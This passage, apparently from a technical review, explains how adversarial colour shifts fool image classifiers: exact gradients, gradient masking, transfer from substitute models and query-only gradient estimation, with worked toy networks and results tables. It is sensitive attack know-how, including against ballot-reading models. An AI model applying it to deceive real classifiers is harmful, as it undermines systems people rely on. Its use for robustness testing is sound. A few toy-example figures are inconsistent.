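The factor ∂x′/∂θ describes how each colour value in the image changes with each colour parameter. The attacker chose the colour map, so they know this factor completely. For a uniform RGB shift its entries are all 0 or 1, and for the RGB version of ReColorAdv they are the interpolation weights.

The factor ∂loss/∂Z describes how the loss changes with the logits. For both losses, the attacker can compute it from the model's output probabilities, but not from the top label alone. For cross-entropy, it is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class, so the cat picture with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% gives (−0.16, 0.11, 0.04). For the margin loss, the attacker needs to know only which incorrect class has the highest logit. The probabilities are enough to find it, because the difference between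 two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

That leaves ∂Z/∂x′, the classifier's Jacobian, which has one row per class and one column per colour value. With 1,000 classes and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 150 million entries. Backpropagation avoids computing the full matrix by starting from ∂loss/∂Z and working back through the network one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's weights.

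### Two networks with the same scores

A very small network shows why the output is no substitute for the weights. It classifies a one-pixel image (R, G, B) as "apple" or "pear" and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

- h₁ = max(0, 2R − 0.4)
- h₂ = max(0, 2G − 0.2)
- h₃ = max(0, B − 0.3)

The logit for "apple" is h₁, and the logit for "pear" is h₂ + 4h₃. For the pixel (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), the hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ output 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the logits are 0.8 for "apple" and 0.6 for "pear", and the label is "apple".

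The Jacobian is the product of the second layer's weights, a table of ones and zeros that marks the active units, and the first layer's weights. Here it is

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pear | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Blue has no effect because h₃ is inactive. Once the blue value passes 0.3, h₃ switches on and the slope of "pear" with respect to blue jumps from 0 to 4. The attacker therefore needs to know the weights and which units the current image activates. They find the active units by running the image through their own copy of the network.

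A second network could compute the logit for "apple" as max(0, 2B + 0.4) and the logit for "pear" as max(0, R). For the same pixel, it returns the same logits as the first network, 0.8 and 0.6, but the gradient of its margin is (−1, 0, 2) instead of (2, −2, 0). The attacker should therefore remove red to fool the first network but add it to fool the second. Lowering red by 0.06 and raising green by 0.06 reduces the first network's margin from 0.2 to −0.04 and changes its label to "pear". The same shift raises the second network's margin to 0.26.

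An attacker who has seen only one pair of scores cannot tell which network produced them, and so does not know which way to shift the colour. Another query with slightly more red would help, because the first network's margin rises with added red and the second's falls.

### What the attacker must hold

To compute the exact gradient, an attacker needs

- the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect,
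- the weights,
- the preprocessing that the image goes through before it reaches the network, and
- a differentiable path from the colour parameters to the loss.

Preprocessing affects the gradient but is easy to overlook. After recolouring each image, Laidlaw and Feizi standardise it by subtracting the dataset's mean from each channel and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation for red is 0.25, this step multiplies the slope with respect to red by four. An attacker who leaves it out also feeds the network a different image, which activates different units. Zhao and colleagues report in a footnote that some of their success rates differ from those in an earlier version of their paper because they changed how they normalise images.

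A prediction service normally returns only labels or scores, not any of these four things. With scores, the attacker can compute ∂loss/∂Z but not the Jacobian. If a service also returned the input gradient, for instance to explain its decisions, the attacker would not need the weights.

### The claim in *Color Backdoor*

Jiang and colleagues contrast their backdoor with three earlier colour attacks, which they say "employed gradient-based methods" to mislead a normal model. Their own attack follows "the more realistic black-box setting" and uses a gradient-free search. The contrast implies that the earlier attacks need white-box access, though they do not state this directly.

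Two of the three papers they cite support the description. Laidlaw and Feizi run projected gradient descent on a loss computed from the classifier's logits. Zhao and colleagues follow the gradient of the classification loss in what they call a white-box scenario.

The third citation is wrong because Hosseini and Poovendran's attack uses no gradient and needs only the model's top label. It shifts the image's hue and saturation at random, checks whether the label has changed, and tries again if it hasn't. This cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro listed it as a black-box attack in *ColorFool* in 2020, three years before Jiang and colleagues published *Color Backdoor*. Of the cited attacks, it is also the most similar to the one Jiang and colleagues propose, since both apply one uniform shift to the whole image.

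A later journal article, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, words the point differently.

| Cited attack | How it searches | Description in *Color Backdoor* | Criticism in the journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Random shifts | Gradient-based | Unnatural images |
| Laidlaw and Feizi | Gradient steps on a colour grid | Gradient-based | White-box only |
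| Zhao and colleagues | Gradient steps on each pixel | Gradient-based | White-box only |

The journal article no longer groups Hosseini and Poovendran with the gradient-based attacks. It makes a stronger claim about the other two, that they "only apply to white-box scenarios". That is true of how the attacker makes the images, but the images can still fool other networks. Those that Zhao and colleagues made with their perceptual attacks on Inception-V3 also fooled three others, though on only 1.2% to 7.2% of the photographs.

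Whether the backdoor setting is "more realistic" depends on what an attacker has access to. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model, but the attacker must get poisoned images into its training data. The attacker also trains a separate model on those images to score candidate tints. Poisoning a dataset may be harder than obtaining a model's published weights.

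The backdoor attack's success without gradients is weak evidence about attacks on normal models. Even with a randomly chosen tint, the backdoor worked on 83.5% to 92.0% of images, depending on the dataset. Poisoned training teaches the model to respond to the tint, so the choice of tint matters less than it does against a normal model.

### Testing the argument

To conclude that every adversarial colour shift requires white-box access, one would have to accept four premises:

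1. Colour attacks follow the exact gradient of the target model's loss.
2. This gradient contains the Jacobian, which depends on the model's weights.
3. The model's output does not reveal the Jacobian.
4. An attacker has no other way to find an adversarial colour shift.

In their standard form, ReColorAdv, AdvCF, cAdv and the perceptual attacks by Zhao and colleagues follow the target model's gradient. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack does not, so gradient-based attacks are only one family of colour attacks.

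By calculus, the Jacobian of any neural network depends on its weights. Two models with different weights may have the same gradient for some image, but an attacker without the weights cannot know whether they do.

An outsider cannot work out the Jacobian from a single reply, but can sometimes do so by comparing several. In the small network above, raising red by 0.01 raises the "apple" logit by exactly 0.02, so two queries give the exact slope of 2. This works because the network is linear until a unit switches on or off. A large network has so many units that even a small change of colour is likely to switch some of them, and a service may also round its scores. Comparing scores will therefore usually give an outsider only an estimate of the gradient.

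The fourth premise is false, and without it the argument does not show that colour-shift attacks in general need white-box access. Hosseini and Poovendran's random search is a counterexample. An attacker can also use the gradient of a substitute model, or estimate the target's gradient from its scores. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues themselves attack normal models with a uniform colour shift found using only the returned class probabilities.

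An attacker who wants the exact gradient of a particular model generally needs white-box access to it. How much they lose without that access depends largely on how many colour parameters they have to adjust.

### When the weights are not enough

An attacker who has the whole model sometimes still gets no useful gradient, a problem known as gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from one leading conference that their designers had all presented as secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

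"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three ways a defence can keep an attacker from getting a useful gradient. The defence may include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may change the image at random before classifying it, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. Or it may pass the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

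When a step in the model has no usable derivative, attackers run the model normally in the forward pass but replace that step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the simplest approximation is to treat it as if it did nothing. If the model makes random changes, attackers average the gradient over many random draws.

This approximation suits colour shifts well. Suppose a classifier first rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels, which are about 0.067 apart. A tiny shift moves almost no values to a new level, so the computed gradient is zero. But a shift of 0.05 moves about three quarters of the values up by one level if they are spread evenly between the levels. The average change is then 0.05, the same as without rounding. An attacker can therefore ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and still get a good estimate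 of how the tint affects the image as a whole.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in quantised networks, which store and process numbers at low precision to run on small devices. It warns that their vanishing gradients give a false sense of security, because an attacker can compute gradients on a full-precision version instead.

Masking can also arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on all three of their convolutional networks. Some images kept their correct label even when the attack could change the pixels without limit, which would allow it to replace an empty bubble with a filled one. The attacks failed because the gradients came out as zero in the numerical computation.

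Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by replacing the loss with one based on the difference between the logits, much like the margin loss. The problem probably came from ∂loss/∂Z, which for cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident. The Jacobian is a less likely cause because their networks had ordinary weights and a differentiable path. If so, the attack failed because of the one model-dependent factor that an outsider with access to the scores can also compute.

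*Keep It Real* (2025) finds both masked and useful gradients in classifiers that, as a defence, compress and reconstruct each image before labelling it. One compression model, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its true gradients well, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used approximate gradients. Another model, trained to produce more realistic reconstructions, resisted all of these attacks much better. Against this model, attacks using the true gradient were the most effective or close to it, although an approximation sometimes worked better when the changes to the image were large.

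Following a correct gradient can still produce a weak attack when the attacker adjusts only one or two numbers. In tests by Hsiung and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network kept 81.8% accuracy after ten gradient steps on the hue, compared with 5.7% after Hosseini and Poovendran's random search. The comparison is rough, because the random search could also change the saturation, had up to 1,000 tries per image and was run on a different network. But a random search can jump straight across the colour wheel, while a search in small steps may get stuck.

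According to Athalye and colleagues, if random search or a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, the white-box attack is probably not working properly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that researchers still have no standard procedure for detecting masking in every kind of system.

### When the weights are public

Many developers build an image classifier by downloading a pre-trained encoder, a published network that turns an image into a list of features. They then add a small final part, the head, which turns the features into labels. An outsider can download the same encoder.

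For such a model, the Jacobian is itself a product:

∂Z/∂x′ = (∂Z/∂features) · (∂features/∂x′)

If the developer has left the published encoder unchanged, the attacker can compute ∂features/∂x′ exactly and lacks only the slope of the head. The attacker can then search for the tint that moves the features furthest from their original values, hoping that the head will output a wrong label. If the developer has fine-tuned the encoder (trained it further on their own images), its weights differ from the published ones and the attacker's gradient is only approximate. A developer who deploys a published classifier unchanged gives outsiders full white-box access.

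Two papers take this situation as their threat model. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who has downloaded the encoder but knows nothing about the developer's task. The attacker wants images that steer any model built on the encoder towards a chosen result, even after fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers a defender who cannot influence how others trained the encoder but has full control over the fine-tuning. Both papers concern changes too subtle for people to notice, so they don't show how well a visible colour shift would work without access to the head.

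Regulation can also make a model's workings public. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the newest US guidelines for voting systems require vendors to publish how their machines classify a ballot bubble, which makes white-box attacks realistic. When they wrote, no manufacturer had been certified under these guidelines, so the researchers attacked common types of network instead of a real vendor's model.

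### The owner's access

A model's owner always has white-box access and can use these attacks to test the model before someone else attacks it. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to learn how a system would perform against a worst-case adversary. An owner can run ReColorAdv or AdvCF on a set of test images and count how many predicted labels change, even if no outsider will ever see the weights.

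Testing with only one kind of attack can be misleading. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tried nine types of attack on 16 models. When they counted the worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

Failure to find an adversarial colour shift is weak evidence that none exists. As Athalye and colleagues note, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to break a defence. For a colour map with few parameters, the model's owner can add a random search to the gradient attack with little extra computation. If the random search finds more errors, the gradient attack has underestimated the model's weakness.

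## Using the gradients of a substitute model

An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can compute the gradient on a different model. They download or train a classifier for the same task, run a colour attack on this substitute model until it mislabels the image, and send the resulting image to the target. The search needs no feedback from the target. The attack works if the image transfers, meaning that the target mislabels it too.

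### Why one image can fool two models

A small uniform colour shift changes a model's margin by roughly the sum of each channel's shift times its gradient entry. Suppose the margin is 0.2 on both models, and its gradient over red, green and blue is (2, −2, 0) on the substitute and (1, −1, 1) on the target. Lowering red and raising green by 0.06 takes the substitute's margin to −0.04, which changes its label. The target's margin falls only to 0.08, so its label stays correct.

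Both gradients point towards less red and more green, so the attacker can still succeed with a larger shift. Any shift above 0.1 per channel in this direction fools the target as well as the substitute. In attacks that use the margin loss, raising κ produces a larger shift. An attacker with the target's weights would also have lowered blue, and would have needed a shift of only 0.07 per channel. If the gradients had conflicted, as they did for the two small networks in the previous section, a larger shift would only have raised the target's score for the correct label.

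Models that have learned the same shortcuts tend to have similar gradients. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) note in *NatADiff* that ordinary photographs that fool one classifier often fool others. The usual explanation is that classifiers separately learn the same misleading cues, because those cues appear with the same labels in many datasets. For example, a classifier that treats open water as a sign of a shark may fail on a shark lying on sand. Colour can be such a cue. If many classifiers share the link between green and golf carts that cAdv seemed to exploit, the same tint could mislead them all.

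An ordinary gradient attack does not favour such shared cues, however. *TRAIL* points out that the attack lowers the substitute's loss while limiting only the size of the change, so the image transfers only if the target responds to the same features. Taking many gradient steps can make transfer less likely by fitting the change to the substitute's decision boundary. Two common remedies, described in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), are to attack several substitutes at once and to resize and pad the image at random before each step.

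Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, tested an attack that edits photographs with a diffusion model. When they averaged the gradient over varied versions of the picture, the attack's success rate fell from 96.8% to 92.1% on the substitute model but rose from 48.3% to 62.4% on average on other models.

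How well an attack transfers also depends on the choice of substitute. According to *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), transfer can weaken substantially when the substitute and target differ in architecture, training data source or number of training examples per class. *IAP* (2025), which studies adversarial patches, finds that the models' relative size also matters. Most of the tests below use classifiers trained on the same ImageNet photographs, which favours the attacker.

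### AdvCF's transfer results

Zhao and colleagues ran AdvCF on each of five networks and tested the resulting images on all five. In the table, each row shows results for the network that supplied the gradient, and each column for the network tested.

| Gradient from | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.5% | 37.8% | 26.6% | 23.7% | 15.5% |
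| ResNet-50 | 71.0% | 96.8% | 34.7% | 33.1% | 17.2% |
| VGG19 | 67.7% | 40.6% | 95.7% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 69.4% | 46.8% | 34.3% | 94.9% | 15.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% | 88.7% |

AdvCF succeeded 15.5% to 71.0% of the time when it used another network's gradient, compared with 88.7% to 99.5% when it used the target's own. AlexNet was the easiest target and Inception-V3 the hardest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adversarial images transfer more easily from complex networks to simple ones than the other way round.

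The error rate depends much more on the target model than on the substitute. Inception-V3 mislabelled between 15.5% and 17.2% of the images whichever network supplied the gradient, and even the very simple AlexNet was almost as good a substitute as the others. Some of these errors may not be due to the attack. The AdvCF transfer table gives no error rate for unaltered images, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that Inception-V3 mislabelled 4.8% of unaltered photographs from the same dataset.

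Zhao and colleagues also compared AdvCF with five other attacks, using Inception-V3 as the substitute. All six fooled ResNet-50, VGG19 and DenseNet-121 on 27% to 42% of the images. These rates are similar because the researchers had tuned all the rival attacks, not just ReColorAdv, to match AdvCF's transfer rates.

The four colour attacks fooled AlexNet on 56.5% to 69.6% of the images, while the two attacks that change pixels separately fooled it on 25.9% and 30.1%. AlexNet therefore seems unusually sensitive to colour, not just easy to fool in general.

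### cAdv's transfer results

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv, which takes its new colours from a colourisation network, on three classifiers. The caption of their table does not make clear whether each row names the network they attacked. Each row most likely does, because the rows for older attacks list only ResNet-50, which the researchers used to make the comparison images.

| Gradient from | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG19 |
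|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 18.1% | 99.8% | 29.4% |
| VGG19 | 22.9% | 26.4% | 100.0% |

Each attack aimed for a particular wrong label, but these figures probably count any wrong label. The unrounded figure for attacking ResNet-50 directly is 99.83%, which equals the misclassification rate given elsewhere in the paper. The share of images classified as the chosen label was slightly lower, at 99.78%. The gap is larger for a texture attack in the same tables, which caused misclassification for 99.00% of images but produced the chosen label for only 97.99%. The results therefore don't show that an attacker can choose which wrong label the target model gives.

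cAdv still transferred better than two standard pixel attacks, which fooled DenseNet-121 and VGG19 on only 11% to 17% of the images. On ResNet-152, a deeper relative of the substitute ResNet-50, cAdv succeeded 14.1% of the time and the pixel attacks 1.1%. The pixel attacks made much smaller changes, though, so the comparison doesn't show that colour is inherently a better thing to change.

Bhattad and colleagues report that attacks transfer less often when they take colour hints from more clusters, which keeps the picture closer to its true colours. On ResNet-152, success fell from 17.4% with two clusters to 6.5% with eight, but it was only 12.1% with one. Giving the attack more freedom to change colours therefore doesn't always improve transfer.

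### Natural Color Fool

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, argue that earlier colour attacks transfer poorly because they limit the colour changes too tightly. Their attack, NCF, allows large changes but chooses them from colours that similar things have in real photographs. It works as follows:

1. **Build a colour library.** The researchers start from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled regions such as "car" or "mountain". For each of 150 kinds of region, they sort the colour distributions (which colours occur, and in what proportions) into 20 groups and take one example from each.
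2. **Choose target colours.** A separate network divides the attacker's photograph into regions. NCF picks a random distribution from the library for each kind of region and mixes them in proportion to the regions' areas.
3. **Recolour the photograph.** NCF matches the average and spread of the photograph's colours to those of the mixture.
4. **Select with the substitute.** It tries 50 mixtures and keeps the one with the worst margin for the correct label.
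5. **Fine-tune with gradients.** It takes 15 gradient steps on the substitute to adjust the recolouring slightly.
6. **Start again.** It repeats steps 2 to 5 ten times and keeps the most damaging result.

Step 3 works in CIELAB. If μ is the photograph's mean colour and μ_H is the mean of the chosen mixture, a pixel with colour x becomes

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

where T is a 3 × 3 matrix that satisfies

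T Σ Tᵀ = Σ_H

Here Σ and Σ_H are the covariance matrices of the photograph and the mixture, which measure how much each colour coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In one dimension, if lightness has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the photograph, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 in the mixture, then T is 2, and a pixel with lightness 55 moves to 60 + 2 × (55 − 50) = 70. In three dimensions, many matrices satisfy the condition, and NCF uses the Monge–Kantorovich solution, which moves the colours as little as possible on average. Step 5 may then change each entry of T by up to 0.2.

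In these equations, NCF applies the same T and μ_H to every pixel, although Fazlija and colleagues describe it as colouring different segments of the image. The regions affect only the choice of target colours. NCF therefore uses a single colour map defined by 12 numbers, so a blue car and an equally blue sky receive the same new colour. The match to realistic colours is only approximate for any one region, which may help explain why NCF often tints the whole picture strongly.

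### What makes NCF transfer

Yuan and colleagues compared NCF with five earlier colour attacks on six convolutional networks and three vision transformers. The table gives averages over all the targets except the substitute. SemAdv is Hosseini and Poovendran's random search over hue and saturation, and ACE is the predecessor of AdvCF.

| Attack | Search | Substitute: ResNet-18, VGG-19 or MobileNet-V2 | Substitute: Inception-V3 |
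|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | None | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| ACE | Gradient | 22.0% | 20.1% |
| ColorFool | Random | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| ReColorAdv | Gradient | 33.0% | 18.8% |
| cAdv | Gradient | 41.7% | 25.1% |
| SemAdv | Random | 39.4% | 39.8% |
| NCF | Random, then gradient | 57.0% | 46.8% |

NCF averaged 54.5% over all four substitutes, 32.9 percentage points more than the weakest earlier attack and 15.0 more than the best, SemAdv, which uses no gradients.

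The Inception-V3 column is good evidence that gradient attacks overfit the substitute. ReColorAdv and cAdv lost 14 and 17 percentage points when Inception-V3 supplied the gradient, while the two purely random attacks lost none. A random attack uses the substitute only to check whether a colour change works, so it has less chance to exploit that model's quirks.

NCF's transfer also comes mostly from large, realistic colour changes. With Inception-V3 as the substitute, removing the gradient steps lowered average transfer from 46.8% to 38.5%. Removing the colour library instead, so that NCF could only fine-tune the original colours, cut success from 47.6% to 14.2% on ResNet-50 and from 57.6% to 18.6% on VGG-19. These networks already misclassified 7.5% and 11.4% of the unaltered photographs, so fine-tuning alone added only about 7 percentage points on each.

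The larger changes make the pictures look worse, although Yuan and colleagues report that an automatic measure of image quality fell only slightly, from 5.03 to 4.94. NCF's pictures did poorly with SCOOTER's raters, so its transfer rates are better evidence that classifiers share a weakness to strong tints than that an attacker could exploit that weakness unnoticed.

### Colour attacks beside newer diffusion attacks

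Most recent work on transferable attacks without a fixed pixel limit uses diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. A typical attack converts a photograph into the diffusion model's compressed representation, changes that representation using the substitute model's gradient, and rebuilds the picture with the diffusion model. These attacks can alter textures, shapes and backgrounds as well as colours, so they are not colour-shift attacks. Papers on them are still useful here because they include tests of the older colour attacks on newer classifiers.

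Four such papers include the same pair of models, with ResNet-50 as the substitute and Swin-B, a 2021 vision transformer, as the target. The column headings are the names of the papers' own attacks. APA is by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, NatADiff is by Collins and colleagues, and IDATA is by Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026).

| Images | APA paper | TRAIL paper | NatADiff paper | IDATA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
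| Unaltered photographs | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| ColorFool | 5.9% | 7.1% | – | – |
| ReColorAdv | – | 14.6% | – | 28.1% |
| SemAdv | 20.3% | 17.3% | – | – |
| cAdv | 19.3% | 20.1% | – | 24.7% |
| NCF | 19.8% | 25.0% | 31.7% | – |
| The paper's own diffusion attack | 63.8% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 59.3% |

The diffusion attacks fool Swin-B at least twice as often as any of the colour attacks. Collins and colleagues say NCF transfers less well because it can change only the colours of an existing photograph. Their own attack is even less constrained because it generates an entirely new picture, so its success rate is weak evidence of how easily someone could alter a given photograph to fool a classifier.

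The reported success rate of the same colour attack can vary widely between papers. ReColorAdv's rate on Swin-B is almost twice as high in one paper as in another, and NCF's ranges from 19.8% to 31.7%. The papers may use different versions of the pre-trained networks and different image preprocessing, so small gaps between their results mean little.

A colour attack's settings also affect how well it transfers. With Inception-V3 as the substitute, ReColorAdv fooled ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 on 16% to 20% of images when Yuan and colleagues used its default settings, and on 30% to 37% when Zhao and colleagues tripled its colour limit and raised its learning rate. A baseline run with default settings can therefore understate how well a colour attack transfers for an attacker who accepts more visible changes.

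On other recent networks, colour shifts still cause many more errors than unaltered photographs. Pan and colleagues found that images made on ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network, 28.6% of the time with ReColorAdv and 21.0% with cAdv, compared with 3% for unaltered photographs. On the transformer ViT-B, the rates were 31.7% and 36.9%, compared with 6.3%. ViT-H, a much larger transformer, was more resistant in Collins and colleagues' tests. It misclassified 17.2% of NCF images made on ResNet-50, compared with 10.9% of unaltered photographs.

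Inception-V3 is also a poor substitute in the IDATA tests, and a worse one than the paper's averages suggest. Pan and colleagues say their averages exclude the substitute model, but the averages for Inception-V3 include it. Excluding it lowers ReColorAdv's average from 31.3% to 24.6% and cAdv's from 26.8% to 20.8%.

Colour shifts can transfer better than changes to individual pixels, especially between different kinds of network. In the NatADiff tests, ordinary PGD images made on ResNet-50 fooled the transformer Swin-B only 5.5% of the time, barely more often than unaltered photographs did. In tests by Pan and colleagues, DI-FGSM, a pixel attack designed to transfer, fooled the convolutional VGG-19 more often than the colour attack ReColorAdv did (75.8% against 57.6%), but fooled Swin-B less often (17.7% against 28.1%).

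One possible reason is that colour shifts change broad areas of a picture instead of adding fine noise. Pan and colleagues argue that broad changes transfer better because models share more of the coarse structure, so they restrict their diffusion attack to such changes. In their test, however, the restriction lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, though it made the pictures more similar to the originals.

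Transfer was weakest to models with very different training. *TRAIL* tested images made using MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50 on the image-and-text model CLIP and on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 chatbot that accepts images. CLIP misclassified 30.6% of the unaltered photographs, and the five colour attacks raised this to between 33.9% and 39.7%. LLaVA's error rate was 6.9% without an attack and 6.4% to 8.6% with one, so the colour shifts had almost no effect. However, LLaVA's task was easier because it only had to confirm whether a picture belonged to its correct category, while CLIP had to choose among 1,000 labels.

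## Searching for a colour shift by queries alone

An attacker who can submit images to the target model can test colour shifts on it directly, rather than relying on images transferring from another model. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how many colour parameters the attacker adjusts and on whether the model returns scores or only a label.

### Measuring the slope of each parameter

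To measure how the loss responds to one colour parameter, an attacker who sees scores submits the image twice, once with that parameter slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered. If h is the size of the change and eⱼ changes only parameter j, then

slope for parameter j ≈ [ loss(θ + h·eⱼ) − loss(θ − h·eⱼ) ] / 2h

A central difference estimates the gradient by comparing the classifier's outputs when each parameter is raised slightly and when it is lowered slightly. This takes 2d queries for d parameters, and the estimate can replace the exact gradient in the usual attack loop.

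The two-pixel "apple" from the earlier worked example has a margin of 0.1. An attacker who sees the logits but not the weights could shift each channel by h = 0.01 in both directions:

| Channel | Margin when raised | Margin when lowered | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Green | 0.09 | 0.11 | −1 |
| Blue | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1 |

An attacker can estimate the gradient (2, −1, 1) from six queries, and the estimate is exact because this model is linear. Shifting each channel by 0.05 in the direction opposite to the sign of its slope then changes the label to "pear", as it did for the attacker with white-box access.

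Rounded scores make the estimate less accurate. If the model returned probabilities as whole percentages, the attacker would see only 52% or 53% for "apple" and calculate slopes of about 2, −2 and 2. These have the right signs, so a signed step would still work. A larger h reduces the effect of rounding, but on a real network the slope may change over the larger distance.

The cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters:

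| Colour map | Parameters | Queries per gradient | Queries for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue alone | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Uniform RGB shift | 3 | 6 | 600 |
| AdvCF with 64 pieces per channel | 192 | 384 | 38,400 |
| ReColorAdv's CIELUV grid | 49,152 | 98,304 | 9,830,400 |

For a uniform shift, the attacker loses little by not having the weights. For ReColorAdv, backpropagation replaces nearly 100,000 queries at every step.

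An attacker can run ReColorAdv with fewer queries on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, so the attacker can measure the slope for each one with 6,144 queries. They can then calculate the gradient for the grid from these slopes and the known interpolation weights, and they can compute the smoothness penalty without any queries. Even so, the 300 steps that Laidlaw and Feizi use would take 1.8 million queries per image. On a 299 by 299 photograph, which has 268,203 colour values, this method would take more queries than measuring the grid directly.

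### Changing every parameter at once

An attacker can also save queries by changing all the parameters together. In SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), the attacker randomly raises or lowers each parameter by the same amount, queries the classifier, and then repeats the query with every change reversed. The two outputs give the slope along that combined direction. The attacker uses this slope as the gradient estimate for each parameter raised in the first query, and its negative for each one lowered.

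The two-pixel example has four possible pairs of opposite directions:

| First change to red, green, blue | Slope | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| up, up, up | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| up, down, up | 4 | (4, −4, 4) |
| up, up, down | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| up, down, down | 2 | (2, −2, −2) |

The four estimates average to exactly (2, −1, 1), but only the second has the right sign for every channel. An attacker who relied on the first would shift green the wrong way. Using all four pairs would take eight queries, two more than measuring the channels separately.

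NES (natural evolution strategies) works similarly, but draws the size of each change from a bell curve. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, give the formula. With q random directions u and the colour parameters as the input, it becomes

estimated gradient = average over the q directions of [ (loss(θ + ηu) − loss(θ − ηu)) / 2η ] · u

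where η sets the size of the changes. The survey by Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, describes a cheaper estimator that compares each changed image with the same unchanged one. It needs q + 1 queries instead of 2q.

Both SPSA and NES are right on average, but each single estimate contains noise because the attacker cannot tell which parameter caused the change in the loss. For NES with small changes, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

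√( q / (q + d + 1) )

With 50 pairs of queries, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is about 0.96 for a uniform shift, 0.45 for AdvCF's 192 parameters and 0.03 for ReColorAdv's CIELUV grid. A cosine of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

An attack can succeed even with a poor estimate of the gradient. Jiang and colleagues report that an NES attack on individual pixels fooled a ResNet-34 on 96.65% of ImageNet photographs with a limit of 4,000 queries, the same limit they gave their own colour attack. Central differences would have taken 301,056 queries to estimate a single gradient at that image size. An attack on pixels has so many ways to lower the margin that even a direction far from the best one can work. So although an accurate gradient takes more queries when there are more parameters, a large number of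 parameters doesn't by itself rule out an attack by queries.

### When the model returns only a label

With label-only access, all six queries for the central differences in the two-pixel example would return "apple", and the attacker would learn nothing about the slopes.

An attacker limited to queries first needs a colour shift that already changes the label. Suppose they happen to try lowering red and blue and raising green by 0.08 each, which changes the label from "apple" to "pear". They can then halve the shift to 0.04, which still gives "pear", and again to 0.02, which gives "apple". A query at 0.03 gives "pear", so the boundary between the labels lies between 0.02 and 0.03. Each additional query at the midpoint halves the remaining interval.

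Near the boundary, small changes become informative again. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to use them. The attacker submits many random variations of a boundary image, multiplies each variation by +1 if the model mislabels it and by −1 if it doesn't, and averages the results. The average points roughly towards the region of wrong labels. Each reply gives only a sign, so the attacker needs more queries than if the model returned scores.

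With three colour parameters, this still takes few queries. If the attacker starts almost exactly on the boundary of the two-pixel example and raises one channel at a time, the classifier returns "apple", "pear" and "apple". These three queries give the signs of all three slopes, but not their sizes.

Larger search spaces take far more queries. Khine and colleagues compress the image with an autoencoder, search among the compressed versions, and add the resulting change to the original picture. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their images had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.977 after 1,000 queries when any wrong label would do. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, the similarity was 0.701 after 1,000 queries and reached 0.960 only after 10,000. The attack can alter textures as well as colours, so these figures illustrate how many queries label-only attacks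 need in general.

In one comparison, Chen and colleagues' score-based attack on a ResNet-50 did better than a label-only attack in the same kind of compressed space, even when the label-only attack was allowed ten times as many queries.

### Random shifts of hue and saturation

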